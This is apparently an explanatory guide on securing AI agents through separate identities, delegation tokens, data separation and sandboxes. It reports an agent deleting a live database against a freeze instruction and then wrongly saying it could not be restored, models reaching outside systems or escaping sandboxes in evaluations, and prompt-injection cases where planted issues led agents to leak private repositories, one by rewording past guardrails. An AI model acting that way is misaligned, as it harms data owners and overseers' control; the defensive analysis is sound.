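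An agent with its own account leaves clear entries in the tool's log and can work when nobody is signed in. However, anyone who can talk to the agent can use its access, including to projects they cannot open themselves, so it is a confused deputy even if nobody attacks it.

An agent that acts as the user avoids this problem but has all of the user's access, most of which its task doesn't need. The tool also can't tell whether the user or the agent made a call. NIST warns that when an agent runs under a developer's local account, the organisation can no longer prove whether the person or the program did something. According to Microsoft, teams often never decide whether an agent acts under its own identity, the user's, or a mixture. An investigation can then stall even with complete logs, because nobody can establish who authorised the action.

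The usual solution is for the agent to act on the user's behalf under its own name, so the tool receives both identities. GitHub does this for apps a user has authorized. Its audit log lists the user as the actor but marks the entry as coming from an app's token.

### Exchanging one token for another

OAuth token exchange is the standard way to obtain a credential that carries both the user's and the agent's identities. *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines the request and the reply, and distinguishes impersonation from delegation. In impersonation, the agent receives a token that makes it indistinguishable from the user within the rights the token carries. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token records that the agent represents the user.

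For delegation, the agent sends the authorization server a subject token that identifies the user and an actor token that identifies the agent. It also specifies the service it will call and the permissions it requests there. The server checks both tokens. If the user's token has a "may_act" field, which names who may act for that user, the server can check that it matches the agent. The server then issues a new token with the user in its "sub" field and the agent in its "act" field. In one of the standard's examples, the new token is valid for 60 seconds. If the agent sends only the user's token, the result is impersonation instead of delegation.

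The standard defines how to ask for narrower rights but leaves the most important decision, which rights to grant, to whoever runs the server. It doesn't require the server to grant only rights that the user and the agent both have, so a badly configured server could follow the protocol and still issue a token that is far too broad.

Requesting several permissions at several services at once is also risky because, as Jones and colleagues explain, the request covers every permission at every service. If a task needs to read the customer database and write to the mail service, a single request for both also covers writing to the database and reading from the mail service. Two separate requests avoid this.

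When one agent hands work to another, the server can record the chain by nesting one "act" field inside another. The tool must base its decision only on the user, the token's other main fields and the latest agent, not on earlier agents. So if a tightly restricted agent passes a task to a more powerful one, its restrictions don't carry over unless the server narrows the permissions at each exchange. The coalition recommends narrowing them at every step, and forbids any step from granting more rights than whoever delegated the task has.

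Revoking the old token doesn't automatically revoke the new one either, because the exchange creates no lasting link between them. If the operator cancels an employee's token at noon, a one-hour token that an agent obtained from it at 11:55 could work until 12:55. The coalition therefore recommends delegation tokens that last seconds or minutes, along with a central service that tells tools which tokens to reject.

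Support for these tokens is uneven. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft proposal to the internet's main standards body, notes that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent an agent acting for a user across different kinds of token. An operator who connects products from two vendors should therefore check that the second reads the "act" field that the first writes. Tools that accept only their own API keys can't use these tokens, so a program in front of them has to apply the user's limits.

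### The overlap rule

The safest general rule is that an agent working for a user may perform an operation on a resource only if the agent's account, the user's account and the task all permit it.

Suppose the assistant's account can read the same 12 projects as before, and an employee can read 5 projects, 3 of which are among those 12. If the assistant answers using all of its own access, the employee can learn about 9 projects that are normally closed to her. If it uses her account, she gains no access, but the assistant can read 2 projects that nobody meant it to read. Under the overlap rule, the assistant can read only the 3 projects they share, or 1 if her question concerns only one of them.

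| How the assistant acts | Projects it can read | Projects the employee could not otherwise see | Projects outside the assistant's own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| As itself | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| As the employee | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Overlap of assistant and employee | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Overlap that includes a one-project task | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The task limit helps even when the employee is allowed to read all three projects. The project she asks about might contain an injected instruction to copy text from the other two into a public comment. An agent that can read only that project has no text from the others to copy.

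The overlap has to use whole pairs of operation and project. Suppose the employee can edit project A but only read project B, while the assistant can edit B but only read A. They share only two pairs, reading A and reading B. A program that compares operations and projects separately would wrongly allow editing in both projects, because both parties can edit something and both can open A and B.

GitHub applies the agent and user parts of the rule to its apps. According to GitHub's documentation, a token that an app obtains for a user has only the permissions that both the app and the user have. If the app can write to a repository but the user can only read it, the token can only read. The app also can't open a repository for a user who lacks access to it, even if the app is installed there, according to GitHub's guide to acting for users. The operator still has to set the task limit.

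The coalition's sample rule for the invoice agent includes all three parts. It allows a payment only when the caller has the invoice agent's role, the user is an accounts payable analyst, the amount is at most 5,000, the supplier is on an approved list, and a risk score is below 70. The supplier list and the amount limit describe the task more precisely than a role could.

To apply the rule, an operator needs to know what the user can do in the tool at that moment. An employee may have one name in the company's sign-in system and another in the tool, so Vuppala uses a trusted link to connect the two accounts. His workflow also rechecks the employee's eligibility just before granting access, in case she has changed teams since asking. Testing the result with a service account shows only what that account can see.

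The rule has some awkward cases. A manager may be entitled to know the average salary in a department without seeing individual salaries, and strict overlap would prevent an agent from calculating it for her. The agent could instead use its own permissions, but through an operation that returns only the average. An assistant that answers in a group chat should apply the limits of everyone who can read the chat, which may leave it with very little access.

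The rule also applies to each call separately, so it doesn't control what an agent remembers from earlier calls. The coalition describes an analytics agent that reuses one customer's data while working for another. This could happen even if every call followed the rules. The operator should therefore start each user's session with an empty working memory, or at least keep stored memories separate for each user.

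### Narrowing accounts in clouds and databases

Cloud platforms and databases often let the operator restrict an account to far fewer permissions than its assigned role grants. On Amazon Web Services, a program can temporarily take on a role and attach a session policy, a further list of permitted operations and resources. The session can generally do only what both the role and the policy allow. If the role can read every storage folder but the session policy allows reading only one, the session can read only that folder. The operator can therefore apply the task limit from the overlap rule without creating a new role for each task.

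Trusted software outside the agent has to start the session, because an agent that can take on the role itself can do so again without the session policy. On Amazon's cloud, the session policy also doesn't limit access that a resource's own policy, such as a storage folder's, grants to that particular session by name.

Databases such as PostgreSQL can limit an agent's access in several ways. A database role can have permission to read one table and nothing else, so an agent that logs in under that role can't delete the table, whatever query it writes. A view is a stored query that behaves like a table. The operator can create one that leaves out customers' addresses and let the agent read the view but not the table behind it. Row-level security adds a condition to every query, for example that the row must belong to the current customer, so two people can run the same query and get different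 rows.

These layers can undermine each other. By default, a PostgreSQL view reads the underlying table with its creator's permissions. If an administrator created the view, the agent may see rows that row-level security would have hidden, unless the administrator sets the view to use the caller's permissions. The database also needs the current customer's identity, which many applications store in a session setting. An agent that can write its own SQL may be able to change that setting. Limiting the agent to a fixed set of queries, with trusted code supplying the customer's identity, avoids this.

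Administrator credentials bypass many of these limits. In PostgreSQL, superusers and roles with the BYPASSRLS attribute bypass row-level security. So does a table's owner, unless someone has turned on enforcement for owners. An agent that logs in with the account that created the tables may therefore be exempt from every row policy on them.

Supabase hosts PostgreSQL databases and gives each one an API. Its customers often rely on row-level security policies to keep users' data apart, but its service key and the newer secret key that replaces it act through a role that bypasses those policies. Both keys are meant for trusted servers, but they're easy to paste into an agent's settings because everything works with them. The policies still appear in the dashboard and still restrict ordinary users, so a reviewer could easily think they also restrict an agent that uses one of these keys.

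The check takes a few minutes in a test project. The operator creates two users with one row each, and a policy that shows users only their own row. A query run as the first user should return one row. If the same query with the agent's key returns both rows, the policies don't limit the agent. The operator can then have the agent use the signed-in user's token, or create a database role for the agent without the bypass attribute.

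### Costs and failures

Many tools charge per user, and an agent's account may count as a user. If ten agents each have one account for reading and another for writing, they need 20 accounts. At a hypothetical $15 per account per month, that costs $3,600 a year for one tool. This makes it tempting to share accounts, so it's worth asking whether the vendor offers a free or cheaper account type for programs.

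Vendors' terms can also make it harder to give each agent its own account. Some limit how many accounts one customer may hold or forbid programs from registering accounts, and others restrict automated use in general. An operator who ignores these terms risks having the vendor suspend the account in the middle of a task. The terms may also require a named person to accept responsibility for an automated account, which is good practice anyway.

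There can quickly be too many accounts to track by hand. In @IT's *企業が知らない“野良ID”、「想定よりはるかに多い」*, a Japanese interview, SailPoint chief executive Mark McClain said that trials at customers' companies always find far more agents and other non-human accounts than the customer expected. SailPoint sells software for managing such accounts, so McClain has an interest in making the problem sound large. The coalition recommends a register of each agent's owner, version, risk level and status. When the operator retires an agent, its entry shows which accounts to close.

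Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* describes a related failure called "identity drift", in which an agent gains new abilities but its authorization stays the same. An account approved for an agent that could only summarise documents may carry much more risk once the agent can also run code, even though the account's role in the tool hasn't changed. A change to the agent's tools or model should therefore trigger a new review of its account.

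Shared accounts save money, but they make it harder to tell from the audit log who did what. In one of the coalition's scenarios, an agent uses an engineer's credentials to change production settings, and the logs record only a shared identity. The coalition wants organisations to eliminate shared accounts in the first phase of adoption, but it also permits a "crew" of cooperating agents to share one service account with a group label. This is hard to reconcile with its own advice, because a group label doesn't show which agent made a call.

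The tool's own log is especially valuable because the agent usually doesn't write it. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a security vendor's co-founder, recommends treating an agent's report of its actions as a claim to check against the receiving system's records. This works much better when each agent appears in those records under its own name.

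Agents also often keep access after they no longer need it. Microsoft describes teams that give an agent an owner or administrator role to get a pilot working and never reduce it afterward. Once the pilot works, the team has little reason to risk breaking something by narrowing the role. Setting an expiry date on the first day forces the team to decide whether the agent still needs that role.

A separate account also can't stop an agent from using another account's credentials. A carefully restricted account would not have protected the PocketOS database while the agent could still reach the domain token.

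### NIST's agent identity project

NIST is trying to turn this advice into tested designs. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems from commercial products. The concept paper considers how existing standards could identify agents, limit and delegate their access, and link their actions to people. The candidates include OAuth, MCP, SPIFFE and SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts across many systems. SCIM could help close accounts that are left open after agents are retired.

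The paper consists mostly of questions, including how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need, and whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for a task. Its proposed examples are office assistants, security agents and agents that develop and deploy software, all inside an organisation. The project's initial scope excludes agents from untrusted outside sources.

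The comment period ended on 2 April, and the paper drew more than 600 responses. In October, NIST followed the August post on weak practices with ten design principles, published in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that the principles treat each agent as an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and the part of the system that decides what to attempt should be separate from the part that decides what is allowed. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet every principle.

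The project was still at an early stage in November. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the programme entry for a conference session on 10 November, calls it "planned". NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists its status as "Soliciting Comments" and offers a summary of the responses. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies now have to use for AI. NIST accepts feedback continuously and intends to finish with a practice guide that includes example systems and build instructions. Until the guide is published, operators have NIST's principles but no NIST-tested design to copy.

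## Separating the systems and data an agent can touch

An account can't have fewer permissions than the most limited role the tool offers. If that role can delete everything in a workspace, the operator can still control what the workspace contains. Without changing the agent's permissions, the operator can keep the production database and customer records somewhere the agent's credential can't access.

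If the agent's job is to test changes through the hosting API with 40 operations and 6 environments, the operator can move a staging environment into a separate vendor account and give the agent an account-wide token there. The token still permits all 40 operations, including the 5 permanent deletions, but only on an environment that the company can rebuild.

### Separate accounts for staging and production

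Most hosting platforms let a customer keep staging and production as two projects in one account, but an account-wide credential then covers both. If each has its own account (some vendors call this a tenant), the users and keys are separate, so production rejects a staging token whatever its permissions.

The separation fails if the agent can find a production credential, as happened at PocketOS. It can also fail through connections that are harder to notice. Someone who sets up staging by copying production's settings may also copy the mail service key, and a test run then sends email to real customers. Cloud platforms often let a parent account administer the accounts below it, so an agent with a role in the parent can reach both staging and production. The operator will find these links by running the inventory described earlier from inside staging and trying each credential on production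 systems.

Agents with different jobs also need to be separated from each other. In the Australian Signals Directorate's support-ticket scenario, the attacker who took over the scheduling component moved on from customer accounts to the billing and refund agents, which ran in the same poorly segmented environment, and manipulated payments.

### Copies in place of the original

An agent that only reads or experiments can often work on a copy. Some copies protect the original from damage but don't prevent disclosure, so the operator has to know which risk is the concern.

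A read-only replica is a second database server that continuously copies the first and refuses writes. An agent that compiles sales reports can query it without any risk of deleting a table. A replica is no substitute for a backup, because a deletion on the original usually reaches it within seconds. In PostgreSQL, the usual kind of replica also copies the original's user names and passwords, so the agent's login will work on the original too unless the operator sets the original to refuse it or blocks the network path.

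A masked copy replaces names, addresses and account numbers with invented values. The replacements have to be consistent, so that a customer has the same invented number in the orders and payments tables. Masking tools that work column by column can miss a phone number in the text of a support note. Details that seem harmless can also identify someone when combined. For example, a masked table of 20,000 customers might keep each person's postcode district, birth year and sex. With 100 districts, 60 birth years and 2 sexes, there are 12,000 combinations, or about 1.7 customers for each. If the customers were spread at random, about 19% of them would have a unique combination, and anyone who knew those three facts about such a customer could find their row. Replacing the birth year with a decade leaves 1,200 combinations with about 17 customers each, so almost nobody would have a unique one.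 Real customers aren't spread at random, so a few in thinly populated districts might still be identifiable.

Synthetic data contains no real customer records, provided the program that generated it didn't reproduce records it learned from. But it tends to lack the unusual cases that break software, such as a customer with no surname or an order from 2009 in a discontinued currency.

Some database services can copy even a very large database in seconds by creating a branch, which shares the original's stored data until one side changes it. An agent can test a migration (a scripted change to the structure of the tables) on realistic data in the branch, and the operator can delete the branch afterwards. Trusted software outside the agent should create the branch, because a key that allows managing branches may also allow deleting the original. The branch needs new passwords because it may inherit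 the original's.

| Copy | If the agent deletes everything it can | If the agent discloses everything it can | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only replica | The replica refuses | Real data gets out | The same login may work on the original |
| Masked copy | The original is unaffected | Disguised records get out | Combinations of details can identify people |
| Synthetic data | The original is unaffected | Invented records get out | Rare cases are missing |
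| Database branch | The original is unaffected | Real data gets out | It ages from the moment of its creation |

### Backups under another credential

Backups help with damage that other controls didn't prevent, but only if the agent's credential can't delete them. The safest place for them is a separate account that fetches the data itself with a read-only credential for production. Production then needs no credential for the backup account and should have none. If production has to send the backups, its credential should be able to add files but not overwrite or delete them. Some storage services can also lock a file for a fixed period, during which even the account's administrator can't remove it.

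How much data the company can lose depends on how often it makes backups and how long it keeps them. A nightly backup can miss up to a day of changes. If the operator keeps backups for 30 days and an agent has been quietly corrupting records for 40, every copy contains some of the corruption. Keeping one copy a month for a year covers that case at little extra cost. Someone also has to test restoring the backups now and then, because an untested backup may be incomplete.

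### How a change reaches production

An agent confined to staging can still improve the live system if something else deploys its changes. Typically, the agent edits its own copy of the code and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the changes into the main version. Automated tests run the changed code in an environment without production credentials. A person then reads the changes and approves them. The merge starts a deployment job, and only that job can obtain the production credential.

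The agent's account can propose changes but can't approve them, merge them or start the deployment. It must also be unable to change the files that define the pipeline, at least without a stricter review, because a one-line edit there could make the pipeline print the production credential in a log. On GitHub, the operator can require named people to approve changes to those files, and can keep the production credential in a protected environment that releases it only to jobs from approved branches. These limits depend on the agent having its own account, because an agent that uses a senior developer's account may also have that developer's right to approve other people's changes.

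Database changes need more care than code changes because restoring the old code after a bad release won't bring back a column the release deleted. To avoid this, a team can split the change across two releases. The first stops using the column, and a later one deletes it after a fresh backup.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a similar division among agents, with separate roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", and would prohibit agents from changing their own privileges. They would accept approval by several agents for moderately risky actions, but would also require a person's approval for high-stakes ones.

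### The Replit deletion

The best-known failure to separate development from production happened in July 2025 on Replit, a platform where people build applications by describing them to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying it out and had told the agent to make no further changes. The agent deleted the application's live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it with Replit's rollback feature.

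The freeze was an instruction in a prompt, and the agent had been working on the live application's database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced within days that the company was starting to separate development and production databases automatically. He also promised a mode in which the agent could plan and discuss without changing anything.

Replit has since made this separation standard. The agent builds and tests against a development database, and the published application uses a production one. Changes to table structure reach production when the owner publishes. An agent that repeated the July mistake while building would destroy test data. A bad structural change could still reach production at publication, so the owner has to read the changes first.

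### Permissions that are harmful together

Keeping an agent out of production protects live systems from damage, but it does little to stop the agent from passing on data it was allowed to read. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gave this problem its usual name. It warns against combining three abilities in one agent: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, collect the private data and send it to the attacker.

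Limits set tool by tool can miss this combination. None of the four tools below has all three abilities.

| Tool | Private data | Text from strangers | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox, read-only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sales database, read-only | Yes | No | No |
| Web page reader | No | Yes | Yes |
| Public issue tracker, comments only | No | Yes | Yes |

An agent with the mailbox and the web page reader has the full set, though both tools only read. The web page reader can send data out because requesting a page sends the page's address to whoever runs the site, and that address can contain stolen text. Willison points out that a tool can leak data in the same way when it loads an image or offers the user a link to click. He blames MCP for encouraging people to mix tools from different sources, since no single vendor can then protect them.

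Giving an agent access to both private data and a public outlet is already risky, because the agent may publish something its owner never meant to share. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reports a leak that affected more than 300 organisations and included billing records.

The usual defense against data theft through prompt injection is to remove one of three things: the agent's access to private data, its exposure to untrusted content, or its ability to send data out. According to Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, the last is generally the easiest to remove without making the agent much less useful. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI released to eligible accounts in June 2026, limits outgoing network requests for this reason. An injected instruction can still distort ChatGPT's answer, but it has fewer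 ways to send data to the attacker.

Better models may be making the problem smaller. In an evaluation that Anthropic published in August 2026, the outside firm Trajectory Labs tried 72 injection scenarios on the coding agent Claude Code. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three current models running in its "auto mode", in which an automatic check decides which actions go ahead. If the attempts were independent and typical of real attacks, the true success rate would very likely be below about 0.4%. Counting scenarios instead of attempts raises that limit to about 4%, and real attackers look for scenarios that nobody tested. Willison welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation. He doubted that any such check could catch a malicious software package whose installation looks like a normal part of running the tests. He still advises making sure that any credentials a coding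 agent can see belong to non-production accounts with strict spending limits.

### GitHub's MCP server

GitHub alone can provide all three abilities, because one account often covers public and private repositories. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) demonstrated the problem. A user had given an agent access to everything in their account through GitHub's official MCP server. An attacker posted an issue containing instructions in the user's public repository, where anyone on GitHub can post issues. When the user asked the agent to look at the open issues there, it followed the planted instructions, read the user's private repositories, and put what it found into a public pull request. The pull request disclosed the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

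The user's account allowed every call the attack made. The attack did not exploit a bug in the server, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* also reported. The desktop application asked the user to confirm each call by default, but Invariant Labs found that many people choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

A token limited to the public repository, which GitHub offers, would have prevented the leak because the agent could not have read anything private. Invariant Labs objects that fixed token permissions are often too rigid, and proposes limiting an agent to one repository per session. The agent could then work on a private repository in one session and a public one in the next, without carrying text between them. This rule depends on earlier calls, so a gateway has to enforce it. Invariant Labs sells a product that does this, but its objection is reasonable for a developer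 who works on a dozen repositories.

### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub later built GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system that runs agents and keeps reading separate from writing. The workflows, which GitHub (2026) opened to public preview in June, start an agent automatically when something happens in a repository, such as a new issue. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that GitHub designed the system assuming the agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't.

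The agent runs in an isolated container without secrets, and its GitHub tools are read-only. To write, it submits a request, which the system holds until the agent has finished. Ordinary code then checks whether the workflow's author allowed that type of write and whether the agent has requested too many, for example more than three pull requests in one run. The code also removes secrets and unwanted links from the text. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* describes how a separate job with its own write permission then creates a new issue.

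*GitLost* (Sasi Levi, July 2026) disclosed that an outsider could still extract private data through one of these workflows. Levi's team at Noma Security had set up a workflow that read each issue when someone assigned it and answered with a public comment. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that the planted issue looked like a request from a sales executive. The agent fetched a private repository's README file, which introduces the project, and posted it in the comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but a small change in the wording got past them.

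The write checks were unlikely to stop the comment because the workflow allowed comments, the agent posted only one, and a README needn't contain a password or a suspicious link. The comment was a problem because it put text from a private repository on a public page, and the checks did not compare the text's source with its destination.

Withholding access to other repositories would have been enough to prevent the leak. According to GitHub's FAQ, a workflow can read them only if someone configures a token that covers them. A team that wants an agent with knowledge of its private code can run two workflows. One answers the public and has no such token, while the other has the token but takes requests only from staff and replies only in a private repository. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) quotes technology executive Vijendra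 Malhotra, who advises treating everything in private repositories that an agent can read as "one well-crafted issue away from public."

GitHub also filters what the agent reads. According to GitHub's documentation, the default setting on public repositories admits only content from people with an established role in the project, content that a maintainer has approved, and code already merged. This should keep a stranger's issue away from the agent. But a workflow that sorts incoming bug reports has to read strangers' issues, so its owner has to lower the setting. A separate setting controls which repositories the agent may read, and by default it allows all those that the token covers.

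*Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, a post from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, acknowledges that this filter cannot prevent leaks between repositories. It describes a stricter method called information flow control. Text from a private repository gets a label, and an agent that reads the text takes on the label. The agent can then write only to places with the same label, so it could not post a public comment. When GitHub Next wrote the post, the system tracked these labels but didn't yet use them to block anything. GitHub's product page for the system cites the lethal trifecta and lists six layers of defence, one of which scans proposed writes for anything suspicious. The page doesn't describe any of the six as a rule that keeps private text out of public places.

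Noma suggested that GitHub at least warn customers in its documentation about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub had not done so when The Next Web's *'GitLost'* covered the case. Both GitHub cases were demonstrations by security companies, but attackers are trying the same thing. Microsoft (2026) found injection attempts in public repositories that use AI workflows from several vendors, including instructions in hidden comments that a person viewing the issue wouldn't see.

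### Checking combinations before deployment

An operator can look for dangerous combinations before any agent runs. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to do this for all of a company's agents together, since one agent may be able to influence another that has different permissions.

The method places every resource in a tree, with the company at the top, then divisions, departments and individual systems. The distance between two resources is 2^−(2D+1) times a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2, where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both. In Parisel's example, Finance and Engineering both belong to Operations, one level below the top, so D is 1 and the distance is 1/8 × 1.75, or about 0.22. A resource in Operations and one in Corporate share only the company itself, so D is 0 and the distance is 1/2 × 1.75, or about 0.88.

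The analysis then draws an arrow from one agent to another if their permissions span at least a distance that the operator has chosen and either the first can write something that the second reads or the two can exchange messages. Each agent counts as having the permissions of every agent it can influence through these arrows, and it fails the check if that total spans too great a distance. The operator must also have authorised every arrow.

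The method also checks for agents that can influence decisions about their own access. In the example, a requesting agent writes evidence into a queue, and a second agent reads the queue and decides whether to release something to the first. Both agents stay within the distance limit of 0.5, but the method flags them because the requester can influence the approval. Reviewing each agent's permissions alone would probably miss this influence.

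Parisel applies the method only to this invented company. The operator has to supply the tree, the sensitivity labels and the limits. The distance also doesn't depend on what an agent does to a resource, so the distance between reading a record and deleting it is zero.

The method would probably have missed GitLost, because two repositories in the same organisation would be neighbours in the tree. At the depth of the systems in Parisel's example, the distance between them could be at most 2/128, or about 0.016, far below the limits. The model also doesn't include the strangers who post issues as agents, so it can't mark their text as untrusted.

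A table like the one above for the mailbox and web page reader works better for that case. The operator fills in the three columns for every tool an agent has and combines the rows. If the agent can pass free text to other agents, the operator includes their rows too. Splitting one agent into two therefore helps only if the link between them is limited to fixed fields, as with the separate reader and writer accounts.

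### What separation costs

A nightly copy is 12 hours old on average, so an agent that uses it to tell customers whether an order has shipped will often be wrong about recent orders. A replica is usually only seconds behind, but it contains the real data. Each copy of real data is also another place where personal information is stored, and when a customer asks the company to delete their records, someone has to remove them from every copy.

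Separate accounts double some of the administrative work. A company that uses six tools and keeps staging and production apart in each has 12 sets of users, roles and settings to maintain. The settings in staging and production also tend to diverge, so a change can pass every test in staging and then fail in production because of a setting that exists only there. Creating both environments from the same configuration files, with credentials stored elsewhere, prevents most of these differences.

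Some tasks require an agent to handle both untrusted text and private data. An agent that answers customers' email has to read text from strangers, look up private orders and send replies. The operator can keep all three steps and use trusted code to limit the lookup to orders from the customer who wrote, and to send the reply only to the address on that customer's account. Instructions injected through an email could then expose little more than that customer's own data. Similarly, an agent investigating a production fault for an engineer could have a one-hour login to a replica, with no web access while it holds that login.

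If no such limit fits, a person can approve each message before it leaves, but people approve too readily. Willison describes a test Anthropic published in which 1,053 paid developers worked with a coding agent, and one of the agent's permission requests was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Anthropic's automatic check would have blocked 89% of those commands.

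## Confining the machine and network where the agent runs

A narrow account limits an agent only while the agent uses that account, and a gateway limits only the calls that pass through it. Most coding agents can run shell commands, so they can open any file their system account can read and contact any address the machine can reach. In the earlier hosting example, a gateway cut the agent's reach from 240 pairs of operation and environment to 2. If an old deployment script on the same machine contains the account-wide token, and the machine can connect to the hosting company, the agent can reach all 240 pairs again. The gateway's log would not include those calls, because they would bypass the gateway.

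An agent usually needs both a credential and a network route to get around the gateway, and the PocketOS agent had both. Some internal tools require only the route, because they trust any machine on the company network. It's best to remove both, since removing one can make up for a mistake in removing the other. For example, a token left behind by mistake is much less useful on a machine that can't connect to the tool.

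### What each layer blocks

A process sandbox is a set of operating-system rules that restrict a running program and every program it starts. Claude Code uses bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. The operating system blocks a sandboxed command from writing outside its permitted folders, regardless of the model's goal.

A container gives a program its own view of the files, processes and network. The program still shares the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system that enforces permissions, so a serious kernel flaw could let it escape the container. A virtual machine has its own kernel. An agent that takes full control of that kernel still has to break through the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine, to reach the host.

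Whichever of these the operator chooses, they also have to decide which files go inside. Mounting a folder makes it visible there, either read-only or writable. Egress control restricts which outside addresses the agent can contact, often by forcing all its traffic through a proxy, a program that passes on only permitted connections.

| Layer | What it blocks | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
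| Process sandbox | Writes outside chosen folders, and direct network connections | It may allow reading every file on the machine |
| Container | Access to host files and processes that nobody has shared with it | The agent exploits a flaw in the shared kernel |
| Virtual machine | The same access, and direct attacks on the host's kernel | The agent damages the folders mounted inside |
| Limited mounts | Access to files outside the chosen folders | The agent changes code that someone later runs outside |
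| Egress control | Connections to addresses that are not on the list | Data leaves through an address that is on the list |

File limits and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that an agent with open network access could send out the user's SSH keys, which log in to other machines. If the agent's network access were blocked but its file access were not, it could change system settings to restore its network access.

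Claude Code's built-in sandbox is off by default and applies only to shell commands, according to Anthropic's documentation. The agent's own file-reading tool, local MCP servers and hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain moments) work outside it. By default, sandboxed commands can also read almost any file on the computer, including those that hold credentials. For unattended work, Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* therefore advises running the entire agent process inside a boundary such as a container or virtual machine.

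### The order of setup

An operator can confine an agent by denying all network access, mounting only the workspace, removing credentials, and then opening a single path to the gateway. Starting with everything closed makes mistakes easier to notice. If the operator forgets to allow something, the task fails, whereas a forgotten restriction on an open machine probably goes unnoticed because the task still works.

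For the first step, the operator can start a container with no network. Code inside it then cannot look up hostnames or connect to other machines.

The workspace is the folder that the task needs. The user's home directory should stay outside it, because it often holds SSH keys and cloud logins. Reference material can be read-only. Anthropic's desktop agent Claude Cowork also has a mode that allows writing but not deleting. An agent in such a mode may still be able to empty a file by overwriting it, so the mode doesn't replace a backup. The program that checks file paths must follow symbolic links, which are files that point to other files, before it decides whether a path is allowed. Otherwise a link inside the workspace could lead to a file outside it.

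The agent can also write a file in the workspace that another program later runs with more access. Git, for example, runs scripts from a folder inside each repository. The sandbox that Anthropic publishes for whole processes blocks writes to that folder in the main project. On Linux, it lists the blocked paths only at launch, so it misses any repository the agent creates afterwards. Someone should look through the writable folders after an unattended run.

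An agent can still have access to credentials when the home directory is hidden. Commands inherit the environment variables of the program that starts them, including any keys stored there. On a cloud server, programs can often request the server's own credentials from a local address, 169.254.169.254. Claude Code's proxy refuses hostnames that resolve to that address, but an operator who builds a container has to block it separately.

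Some commands need a credential to work. Claude Code can give them a placeholder, and the proxy outside the sandbox substitutes the real value on requests to hosts that the operator has chosen. This keeps the agent from copying the credential, but the agent can still do anything the credential permits at those hosts. The secret can also be exposed if the operator supplies a pattern to find it in a file and the pattern matches nothing, because the default setting on Linux, "warn", leaves the real file readable.

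The operator can now open the path to the gateway. In a container setup that Anthropic describes, the only way out is a Unix socket (a local connection that appears as a file) to a proxy on the host. The proxy can check destinations, add credentials and log traffic. If the agent runs inside the container, it also needs a path to its model provider. The key for that service can stay outside the container with the other credentials.

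Someone has to check that the network is closed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems during security evaluations. An evaluation partner had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but that search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, including the fourth case. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

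Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several. Anthropic now asks its evaluation partners to verify the sandbox before every evaluation, and to first have the model try to escape it under close supervision. It also recommends writing "You should not access the internet" in the prompt instead of "You do not have internet access", because the second statement is false if the environment is misconfigured.

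An agent can escape even a correctly configured sandbox through an unknown vulnerability. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had done this during an evaluation. Anthropic reviewed its own recent evaluations and found no such escapes, but it did find misconfigurations that its models had used. Most operators are probably more likely to face a misconfiguration than an unknown vulnerability.

### Anthropic's three designs

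Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) is the most detailed public account of confinement in widely used products. Willison, who often complains that sandbox makers document their work too poorly for anyone to know how far to trust it, called the account fantastic. It compares three products, each with a different boundary.

| | Claude.ai, running code | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
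|---|---|---|---|
| Where the code runs | Anthropic's servers | The user's machine | A virtual machine on the user's computer |
| Main boundary | A temporary container | A process sandbox, with approval for exceptions | The hypervisor |
| Files at risk | Those in the container | The local workspace | The folders that the user mounts |
| What the user must judge | Nothing | Shell commands | Nothing |
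| Overhead | Starting a container | Low | Starting a whole virtual machine |

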